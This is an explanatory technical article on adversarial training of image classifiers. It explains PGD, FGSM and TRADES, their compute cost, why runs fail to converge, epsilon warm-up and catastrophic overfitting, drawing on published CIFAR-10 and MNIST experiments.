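# Training stability and limited compute in adversarial training: why runs fail, which tricks help, and how much they contribute

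## What is adversarial training, and why does it cost so much?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model robust. During training, an attack alters each input to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered input and its correct label. The method addresses a weakness that researchers found in image classifiers around 2013. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it with high confidence after changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences, and adversarial training has held up better than most. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that attackers who adapted to the defence could eventually evade most of them.

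Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run the network repeatedly on every batch of images to find a harmful alteration. A training run therefore lasts several times as long as an ordinary one. Some attacks need less computation, but training with them can fail even while the logged metrics look normal. Most of what researchers know about these failures comes from small image classifiers, especially ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

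### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, and most later work starts from their formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta,x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

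- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network.
- $(x,y)$ is an input and its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such draws, which in practice becomes the average over the training set.
- $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the input.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use.
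- $L$ is the loss, usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
- $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation of $x$ can cause.

For images, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most ε. The common choice on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by up to 8. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

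The attacker tries to maximise the inner loss, while the trainer adjusts the network to minimise that maximum. If the worst loss within $\mathcal{S}$ is small, no permitted perturbation can fool the network, even one found by an attack that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody has a practical way to compute for a deep network. The loss has many local maxima as a function of δ, and an attack finds one of them. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst loss, and a tighter bound takes more computation.

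### FGSM, PGD and TRADES

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps the direction, discards the magnitude and moves every value by the full ε. If the loss were linear in the input, this step would solve the inner problem exactly, because it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, which is the most any allowed perturbation could achieve. Real losses are curved, so a direction that is right at $x$ can be wrong over the full step.

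Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which clips each pixel value to within ε of the original image. The attack usually starts at a random point within that range. With a typical α of 2/255, ten steps in the same direction could move a value by 20/255, so the attack could exceed ε without the projection.

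PGD-AT, the standard multi-step method, alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each batch, it runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the input that maximizes it. The attack seldom finds that input exactly, so the weight update is also an approximation.

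To check how well PGD approximates the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The maxima it found were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient steps seldom reach. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tested.

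TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the objective itself and keeps PGD as the attack. It separates getting the label right from keeping the prediction stable:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, regardless of the correct label. β sets the balance between the two terms, with larger values favouring robustness over accuracy on unaltered images.

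Many of these methods also keep a moving average of the weights (EMA). After every update the training code computes

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

and at the end it can use $\bar\theta$ as the model in place of the last θ. A common value of τ is 0.9995. The influence of any one set of weights then halves after about 1,390 updates, which is between three and four epochs (passes through the training set) at CIFAR-10's usual batch size of 128. The average needs a second copy of the weights but no extra run of the network.

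### Counting the passes

Neural-network training consists of forward passes, which compute the output and the loss, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per batch. Adversarial training needs an additional pass for each attack step, because each step requires a new gradient. With K attack steps and one weight update, the total is K + 1 forward-backward passes per batch.

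| Training | Attack steps | Passes per batch | Image passes in 100 epochs of 49,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 4.9 million |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 9.8 million |
| PGD-AT with ten steps | 10 | 11 | 53.9 million |

TRADES with ten steps needs at least one more pass than PGD-AT, because its weight update runs both the clean and the altered images through the network. Extra processors can speed up training by splitting the images in a batch between them, but they can't run the steps of an attack in parallel, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

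On this count, PGD-AT with ten steps should take 5.5 times as long as FGSM training. Pan and Yao (2026) measured a ratio of 3.5 in *FastAT Benchmark*, which compares some twenty fast methods under common settings. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs took 6,954 seconds with PGD-AT and 1,996 with FGSM. Peak memory hardly differed (1.30 GB against 1.39 GB), so the whole penalty was in time. Weight averaging added about 1% to PGD-AT's training time.

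It is unclear whether fixed overhead explains the gap, because Pan and Yao do not state how many attack steps their PGD-AT takes in training. If passes took up all the training time and were equally long, a ratio of 3.5 would correspond to about six steps. If the number is ten, the two times imply that each pass per batch adds about 550 seconds to a run and that other work takes about 890 seconds in each run. Some of that other work is testing, since the benchmark runs ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. By the same arithmetic, these tests account for little more than 110 of the 890 seconds.

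Passes also differ in how much computation they need. An attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, so efficient code can skip those for the weights, which saves roughly a third of the pass. That alone would lower the expected ratio for ten steps from 5.5 to about 4.6. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, the measured ratio is again 3.5. Fixed overhead should take up a smaller share of the time there, so the unchanged ratio weakly suggests that the runs used fewer than ten steps. The measured times give a fair estimate of the time a user of this code would save by switching to FGSM, about 70%, but they don't test the K + 1 rule well.

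### Why one robustness score is not enough

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a specified attack. When that attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure for that ε, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

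A ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with PGD-AT scored 82.5% on clean images, 53.6% under PGD-10 (ten steps of 2/255, with five random restarts) and 48.5% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one raises the ordinary loss and the other pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square, alters random square patches and uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The attacks need no tuning, so scores from different papers are easier to compare.

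A gap of five points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is normal. A much larger gap suggests gradient masking, in which the network's gradients are unreliable for attacks that follow them. The loss around an image may be so flat, or slope in such an unhelpful direction, that a few gradient steps fail to find a damaging perturbation even though one exists well within ε. AutoAttack includes Square partly because it doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method SSAT scored 52.4% under PGD-10 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

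Gradient masking can make a failing network look better than a sound one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) followed FGSM training as it broke down. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD defeated the network. The weaker attack took steps of 2/255, so it could move at most 6/255, which is less than ε, and it relied on gradients that were no longer informative. FGSM accuracy also rose, and it is the only measure of robustness that FGSM training produces as it runs.

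Ten PGD steps are not always enough to reveal a failed run either. One of Pan's runs, with a stronger single-step method, ended at 59% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images, which looks like a success. On the test set, it scored 25.6% under fifty-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack, while runs of the same method that did not fail reached about 50% under AutoAttack. The only visible anomaly was a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with roughly 80% for the runs that did not fail. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution. This explanation is puzzling because the validation images were not used to update the weights, and Pan reports no test of it. AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch, so most projects monitor PGD-10 accuracy during training and learn the AutoAttack score only at the end, when the compute has already been used.

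### Four ways a run can "fail to converge"

Practitioners use the phrase loosely for different failures, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, stopping early saves a run whose robustness has begun to decline, but leaves a run that is still learning undertrained.

Sometimes the network learns nothing and gives every image the same answer. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy then both stay at 10%, and the loss stays near 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) reports constant classifiers in some runs with large ε. Accuracy can also be at chance level when training has worked. Networks with batch normalisation store running statistics of their internal signals, and a model made by averaging weights can fail if its statistics were computed with other weights. Pan found that averaged weights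 scored at chance level until he recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images.

A network can also learn well for a while and then lose its robustness almost at once. This is called catastrophic overfitting, and it occurs mainly in single-step training. In Pan's FGSM run, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast attacks, describes the same pattern, in which robustness to PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to FGSM climbs rapidly. Pan's rule for detecting catastrophic overfitting in a training log is that PGD-10 accuracy must drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The last condition distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from a general breakdown of training, in which FGSM accuracy would fall too.

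Late decay, called robust overfitting, is slower and also affects multi-step training. Robust accuracy on the test set peaks and then falls over many epochs, while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. The usual remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint or to stop soon after the learning rate drops. The original TRADES code lowers the rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76.

Finally, training may simply end too soon. Adversarial training converges much more slowly than ordinary training, as Liu and colleagues note, and people with limited compute may be tempted to cut epochs first. Among 21 published CIFAR-10 methods whose settings Pang and colleagues collected, training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. If robust accuracy is still rising at the last epoch, the run is unfinished. A flat curve does not prove that the run was long enough, because most schedules shrink the learning rate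 towards the end, and any curve levels off when updates are tiny. Finding out whether more epochs would have helped takes the compute for a second run with the whole schedule stretched.

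## Why does training sometimes fail to learn anything at all?

If a network gives every input the same prediction, its accuracy is no better than guessing, but an attacker can't lower it because no perturbation changes the prediction. Ordinary training leaves this state quickly, while adversarial training can stay in it for a whole run. Sometimes a constant prediction is the best one available against the attack. In other cases, better weights exist, but the optimiser doesn't reach them from its starting point. A classifier with a single weight can show both cases.

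### An example with one weight

Take two classes with one data point each: x = +1 with label y = +1, and x = −1 with label y = −1. The classifier computes the score wx and predicts its sign. The margin ywx is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who may move x by up to ε can lower the margin by ε|w|, so the worst-case margin of both points is

$$m(w) = w - \varepsilon|w|$$

For positive w this equals |w|(1 − ε). A negative w misclassifies both points even without an attack. The training loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), the usual cross-entropy for two classes.

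With ε = 0.6, a weight of 5 gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13, and larger weights bring the loss closer to zero. With ε = 1.2, the same weight gives a margin of −1 and a loss of 1.31. At this ε, a weight of zero gives the lowest possible loss, 0.69, so a perfect optimiser would end at a weight of zero. For any ε above 1, the attacker can move both points to x = 0, where any answer is wrong for one of them, so even a more complex classifier cannot beat the 50% accuracy of a constant answer.

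A perfect classifier exists when ε < 1, but the gradient near w = 0 gives little help in finding it. The slope of the loss is −(1 − ε)/2 just above w = 0 and −(1 + ε)/2 just below it. In ordinary training (ε = 0), both slopes are −0.5. At ε = 0.9 they are −0.05 and −0.95, so the gradient towards the solution just above zero is a tenth of its ordinary size, and a tiny change in w across zero changes the gradient by 0.9. Similar problems appear in deep networks, which also start with small random weights.

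### What a large ε does to the gradients

Liu and colleagues proved a counterpart of the ε > 1 case for linear classifiers with three or more classes: once ε is large enough, zero weights minimise the loss. If the classifier adds no constant to its scores, an all-zero input gets the same score for each of the K classes, so its loss is log K whatever the weights are. An attacker who can reach that input can therefore always cause a loss of at least log K. Zero weights give exactly this loss on every input, so no other weights can do better. For an image, this argument requires an ε as large as the brightest pixel value, far above the usual 8/255. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks, so Liu and colleagues turned to measurements.

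Researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of ε and followed the first 2,000 weight updates. With a larger ε, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly, and the training error fell later. This reversed over the last 2,000 updates, when the gradients almost vanished in ordinary training but stayed large with a large ε, and the weights kept bouncing around. Experiments on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, showed the same pattern.

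A second result concerns how abruptly the gradient can change. Write $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss averaged over the training set. For any two sets of weights,

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights when the input is fixed, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast it changes with the input. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right goes to zero, but the second does not, because a slight change in the weights can make a quite different perturbation, up to 2ε away, the worst one. The gradient used to update the weights may therefore be out of date after one step. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

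The inequality only limits how far the gradient can jump, and real jumps could be much smaller. To look for them, Liu and colleagues shifted the weights of trained networks slightly in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found. The perturbations differed sharply when the weights moved along the direction in which the loss curves most, but were nearly the same along random directions. The curvature in that direction also grew with ε. This is good evidence for instability late in training, but the small early gradients are more relevant to runs that never start learning.

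Networks built from ReLU units can also get stuck permanently. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every training image is called dead. Adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation affects them. If a whole layer dies, no gradient passes back through it, and the later layers receive the same signal for every image. The network is then a constant classifier, and further updates can't make it depend on the image again. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens when the network is narrow and ε is large.

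### Raising ε gradually

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to start with ε = 0 and raise it during training, which is known as ε warm-up. In the linear version, the value at epoch d is

$$\varepsilon(d) = \min\big(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\, d/D\big)$$

where D is the length of the warm-up period. In their MNIST runs the target was 0.4 and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ was 0.8, so ε reached its target halfway through the period and then stayed there. A cosine version rises slowly at first and faster later. Neither needs extra passes through the network.

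In the one-weight example, warm-up starts training with a slope of −0.5, so w has moved well away from zero by the time the attack is strong. If the target ε is 0.9, w then keeps growing slowly, without jumps in the gradient. If the target is 1.2, w grows at first but returns to zero once ε passes 1, so warm-up achieves nothing. Warm-up can therefore help the optimiser reach a robust solution only if one exists.

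Liu and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with ε = 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is a severe setting, since at ε = 0.5 the attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. Using the Adam optimiser with constant learning rates, they found that raising ε gradually gave good results over a wider range of rates than keeping it constant. It sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones.

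The more common precaution in deep learning is to warm up the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Liu and colleagues tried this on the same task, keeping ε at 0.4 and raising the learning rate from zero over the first ten epochs. They tested three final rates, with five runs each. At the lowest, 0.0001, the results were worse than the best ones from ε warm-up. At 0.0003 and 0.001, some runs did well and others failed to converge. A plausible reason is that learning-rate warm-up shortens the early steps without changing the gradients, so when the gradients are already too small to move the weights off their starting point, the weights stay there longer.

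Network size also affects whether training converges. Liu and colleagues recount that when Mądry and colleagues made a network smaller, adversarial training failed to converge at sizes where ordinary training still worked. The LeNet experiments show that such failures don't always mean the network is too small to represent a robust classifier. At a quarter and an eighth of the usual width, training with a constant ε, which applies full-strength attacks from the first update, failed to converge, while both warm-up schedules gave competitive results with the same networks. The experiments used the learning rate that best suited constant ε, so the comparison did not favour warm-up.

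### Wrong labels and very large perturbations

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, also separated capacity from optimisation. They trained a 28-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using either the true labels or random ones, which the network could fit only by memorising each image and its perturbed versions. With the true labels, PGD-AT and TRADES both reached almost 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, TRADES still did so, but PGD-AT failed to converge. Since TRADES could fit the random labels with the same network, a lack of capacity can't explain PGD-AT's failure.

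PGD-AT kept failing when Dong and colleagues tried larger networks, three optimisers, a lower learning rate and different schedules. Replacing PGD with a single-step attack didn't help. Lowering ε to 1/255 helped, but training still failed at 2/255. The contrast with TRADES also appeared on two other datasets, with two other architectures and with a different measure of perturbation size.

Dong and colleagues found that PGD-AT also fails to converge in two settings less artificial than purely random labels. It failed when 80% of the labels were noisy, and it failed with correct labels at ε = 64/255, where TRADES reached about 50% accuracy on the training set.

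The difference comes from how the two losses use the label. TRADES applies the label only to the unaltered image, and its KL term penalises changes in the prediction when the image is altered. A constant classifier's prediction never changes, so the penalty and its gradient are both close to zero near such a classifier. In the one-weight example, the penalty is about βε²w²/8 for small w. Its slope is zero at w = 0, so the whole TRADES loss has a slope of −0.5 there for every ε, as in ordinary training. The network first learns from unaltered images, and the penalty has more effect as the predictions begin to vary. PGD-AT has no such first stage because it applies the label to the altered image from the first update.

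The measurements fit this account. Early in TRADES training, the gradient of the KL term was much smaller than that of the ordinary loss, and during the first 25 epochs on random labels, clean accuracy began to rise but robust accuracy did not. When Dong and colleagues shifted freshly initialised weights slightly in a random direction, the gradient of PGD-AT changed abruptly, while those of TRADES and the ordinary loss changed more smoothly. They also prove a bound for PGD-AT with an additional term proportional to 2ε, much like the one from Liu and colleagues. They acknowledge that this bound can't show which method is more stable, because TRADES has a similar bound with a different unknown constant.

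More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed only the path of PGD-AT. They trained on a mixture of the ordinary and the adversarial loss,

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \gamma \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

and raised γ gradually from 0 to 1. Training on random labels then converged. At γ = 1 the loss is exactly that of PGD-AT, so the method can handle the task once the network has had an easier start. The mixture works much like ε warm-up. In the one-weight example its slope just above w = 0 is −(1 − γε)/2, the same as for PGD-AT with the smaller perturbation size γε.

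Dong and colleagues compared the gradients from 100 correctly labelled and 100 wrongly labelled training images. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled images initially produced larger gradients, which moved the network in a useful direction. In PGD-AT, the two groups produced gradients of almost the same size, so with 80% label noise the wrong labels could outweigh the right ones.

The result at ε = 64/255 is harder to interpret, because TRADES can avoid constant prediction even where no robust classifier exists. In the one-weight example with ε = 1.2 and β = 6, the TRADES loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.2. That classifier labels both points correctly, but the attacker can flip both, so its robust accuracy is 0%, compared with 50% for a constant answer. Dong and colleagues don't give separate clean and robust figures for the ε = 64/255 run. The 50% in that run shows that TRADES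 learned something about the images, but not that PGD-AT missed a robust solution.

### How much does warm-up help in ordinary settings?

Warm-up hardly helps in the most common setting. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT at ε = 8/255 and raised either ε or the learning rate linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.51% without warm-up, between 48.12% and 48.37% with learning-rate warm-up, and between 48.17% and 48.48% with ε warm-up. All six warm-up results are slightly lower than the baseline, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. The baseline already learned without trouble, so warm-up had no failure to prevent. Of the 21 published methods in their survey, two warmed up ε and two warmed up the learning rate.

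Liu and colleagues found a gain of 1.0 to 1.5 points under PGD-10 for a ResNet-18 at the same ε. But their network was half as wide as the standard one, and a constant ε causes the most trouble in narrow networks. They also tested the final weights after 200 epochs, whereas Pang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. Robust overfitting may have lowered the scores of the final weights, and a schedule that spends less time at full ε might reduce that overfitting. Either difference could explain the gain even if there was no problem at the start of training. For a VGG network, an older convolutional design, ε warm-up improved clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points but left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

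*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) reports a much larger effect, but its warm-up starts training at full strength, the opposite of ε warm-up. The method gives every training image its own ε, which it raises when the network still classifies the image correctly under a stronger attack and lowers when the current attack succeeds. An untrained network fails on most images, so the method would begin by lowering ε almost everywhere. To prevent this, Balaji and colleagues first train for several epochs with ε = 8/255 for every image.

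On CIFAR-100, this first phase raised the accuracy of a wide ResNet under 1,000-step PGD from 13.71% to 24.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.48% to 68.80%. Without the first phase, the network classified clean images well but had little robustness, as one would expect from training with values of ε that are too small, so constant prediction was not the problem. Ordinary PGD-AT with a fixed ε reached 25.49% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 59.58%. The network trained with the first phase was therefore nearly as robust as the PGD-AT network and about nine points more accurate on clean images.

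Balaji and colleagues say that robustness is lost without this phase because ε shrinks rapidly while predictions are still random. That explanation is incomplete. Their published settings let an image's ε change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, so ten bad epochs could lower it by at most 1.9/255. A low starting ε would explain the loss better, but the paper doesn't state where ε starts in the runs without the first phase.

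| Source and network | Type of warm-up | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy under PGD, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, LeNet, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Rising ε | 98.4% → 98.9% | 91.4% → 93.3–93.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, VGG, CIFAR-10 | Rising ε | 71.8% → 74.9–76.4% | 43.8% → 43.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, half-width ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Rising ε | 81.4% → 81.5–81.6% | 45.0% → 46.1–46.5% |
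| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Rising ε | 82.5% → 82.6–82.8% | 53.6% → 53.3–53.7% |
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Rising learning rate | 82.5% → 82.3–82.6% | 53.6% → 53.3–53.4% |
| Balaji and colleagues, wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Uniform ε before individual ε | 92.6% → 90.7% | 45.1% → 48.5% |
| Balaji and colleagues, wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Uniform ε before individual ε | 75.5% → 68.8% | 18.1% → 26.2% |

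The attack takes 50 steps on MNIST and 10 elsewhere, and ε is 8/255 in all the CIFAR tests. The MNIST row compares only runs that learned something, so it leaves out the largest benefit of ε warm-up, which is that a narrow network or a run with a poorly chosen learning rate can learn at all.

### When to expect a benefit

ε warm-up should matter when training at full strength has difficulty getting started. The likely cases are a large ε, a narrow network or a learning rate outside the range that a constant ε tolerates. Many wrong labels probably belong on this list, since a gradual change from the ordinary to the adversarial loss rescued PGD-AT on random labels. That experiment did not include ε warm-up itself, and Dong and colleagues report no such rescue for 80% label noise or for ε = 64/255. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the expected change in robust accuracy is a few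 tenths of a point at most, in either direction.

Loss and accuracy stay at chance level in a stalled run, so it is easy to recognise within a few epochs, before it has used much compute. A short run with ε = 0 and otherwise identical settings then helps to find the cause. If that run doesn't learn either, the problem is in the code, the data or the ordinary training settings, and warm-up won't fix it. If it does learn, a next step that takes little extra compute is to raise ε slowly. Using TRADES or pretrained weights also avoids an adversarial start from random weights. A network that learns at small ε but returns to constant predictions as ε rises may have reached the limit of what its architecture or the data allow. In that case, a longer warm-up would only delay the collapse, and it is more useful to reduce the target ε or widen the network.

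## Why does single-step training suddenly lose its robustness?

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter described catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in single-step training. Researchers now largely agree that the network loses robustness because the single step stops finding perturbations that raise the loss, so training no longer makes the network resist them. They disagree about why the step starts to fail.

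### The collapse, batch by batch

Most training logs record one value per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights and their moving average every 100 batches. An epoch has about 383 batches at the usual batch size of 128. The runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 for all three random seeds.

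| Measured on the current weights | Last sound checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks push the pixels in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are at right angles. Over the same period, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 and a cosine of at least 0.75.

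Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches. Individual images lost their robustness in a fairly regular order, and a second run with a different seed produced a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). Of the validation images that the network initially classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These images started with smaller margins (the score of the correct class minus the next highest score), with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest.

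Pan also reports a short warning period, in which the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the cosine is still 0.82 at the last robust checkpoint. Pan smoothed the curves that show the decline, and smoothing spreads an abrupt drop over more batches, so the warning period may be shorter than reported.

### How one step can mislead training

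Suppose that an attacker can change an image in only one direction, by an amount δ between −8 and 8, and that the change in loss is

$$g(\delta) = \delta - \frac{2\delta^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 8$$

At δ = 0 the slope is +1, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 8. The loss there changes by g(8) = 8 − 16 = −8, whereas a linear loss would rise by 8, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. The maximum is at δ = 2, where the loss rises by 1. PGD with steps of 2 reaches this point in one step and stays there because the slope is zero. FGSM training uses only δ = 8, so the weakness at δ = 2 never enters the training loss.

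Once the curve bends this far, ordinary gradient descent can also make the weakness worse. If we multiply the whole curve by a positive number s, the FGSM step changes the loss by −8s, while the worst perturbation raises it by s. A weight update that increases s therefore lowers the training loss but raises the worst-case loss.

FGSM fails at lower curvature when ε is larger. If the loss as a function of the perturbation δ is δ − cδ², FGSM finds the true maximum when c is at most 1/(2ε) and lowers the loss when c exceeds 1/ε. Doubling ε halves both limits, which fits the observation that catastrophic overfitting is more common at large ε.

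Real networks show a similar pattern. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), reports that large perturbations damage a robust network more than small ones do, but that small ones do more damage after the collapse. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) likewise describes networks that appear robust at the full ε but fail at smaller perturbations.

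### Curvature and misaligned gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how quickly the loss departs from a straight line. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

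where each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε. The measure is 1 if the loss is linear throughout this range, the case in which FGSM is exact.

In the paper's ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. Test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Alignment is also high in a freshly initialised network (0.85 for ResNet-18), which explains why FGSM training works at first.

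The same failure occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at ε = 10/255, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, which is good evidence that a few weights can cause the failure in a tiny network. However, they could not find comparable filters in deep networks.

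Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ruled out an earlier explanation from Wong and colleagues, that FGSM fails because it trains only on the extreme case in which every pixel changes by exactly ε. They forced the perturbations from PGD-10 to the same extremes, and training still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0% for FGSM. Since FGSM and the modified PGD-10 both changed every pixel by ε, the difference between their results must come from how each attack chooses its direction.

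A random starting point before the FGSM step delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed this to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. In their tests, the random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255. At ε = 8/255, shortening the FGSM step to 7/255 gave almost the same robust accuracy as the random start. However, *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, by Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), notes that a later method with stronger noise prevents the collapse even though its perturbations are larger, so length can't be the whole explanation.

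Adding a loss term that keeps gradients aligned prevents the collapse. This is stronger evidence that curvature is a cause than timing alone, but it does not explain why training makes the loss so curved.

### Images on which the attack lowers the loss

In the example with one direction, the perturbed image has a lower loss than the original. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, counted such cases during training. They call an example abnormal if

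$$L(\theta,x+\eta+\delta,y) < L(\theta,x+\eta,y)$$

where η is the random start and δ is the step that should have raised the loss.

A single-step training run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, twice the usual size, collapsed in epoch 9. A few abnormal examples existed before the collapse, and the loss was more curved around them than around other images. Their number increased 19-fold in epoch 9, and by epoch 10 it was about 66 times the earlier level. During the collapse, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

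Lin and colleagues propose that training on abnormal examples bends the decision boundary further, which in turn creates more abnormal examples. The timing offers some support, because the perturbation began to change the network's outputs drastically on abnormal examples one epoch earlier than on normal ones.

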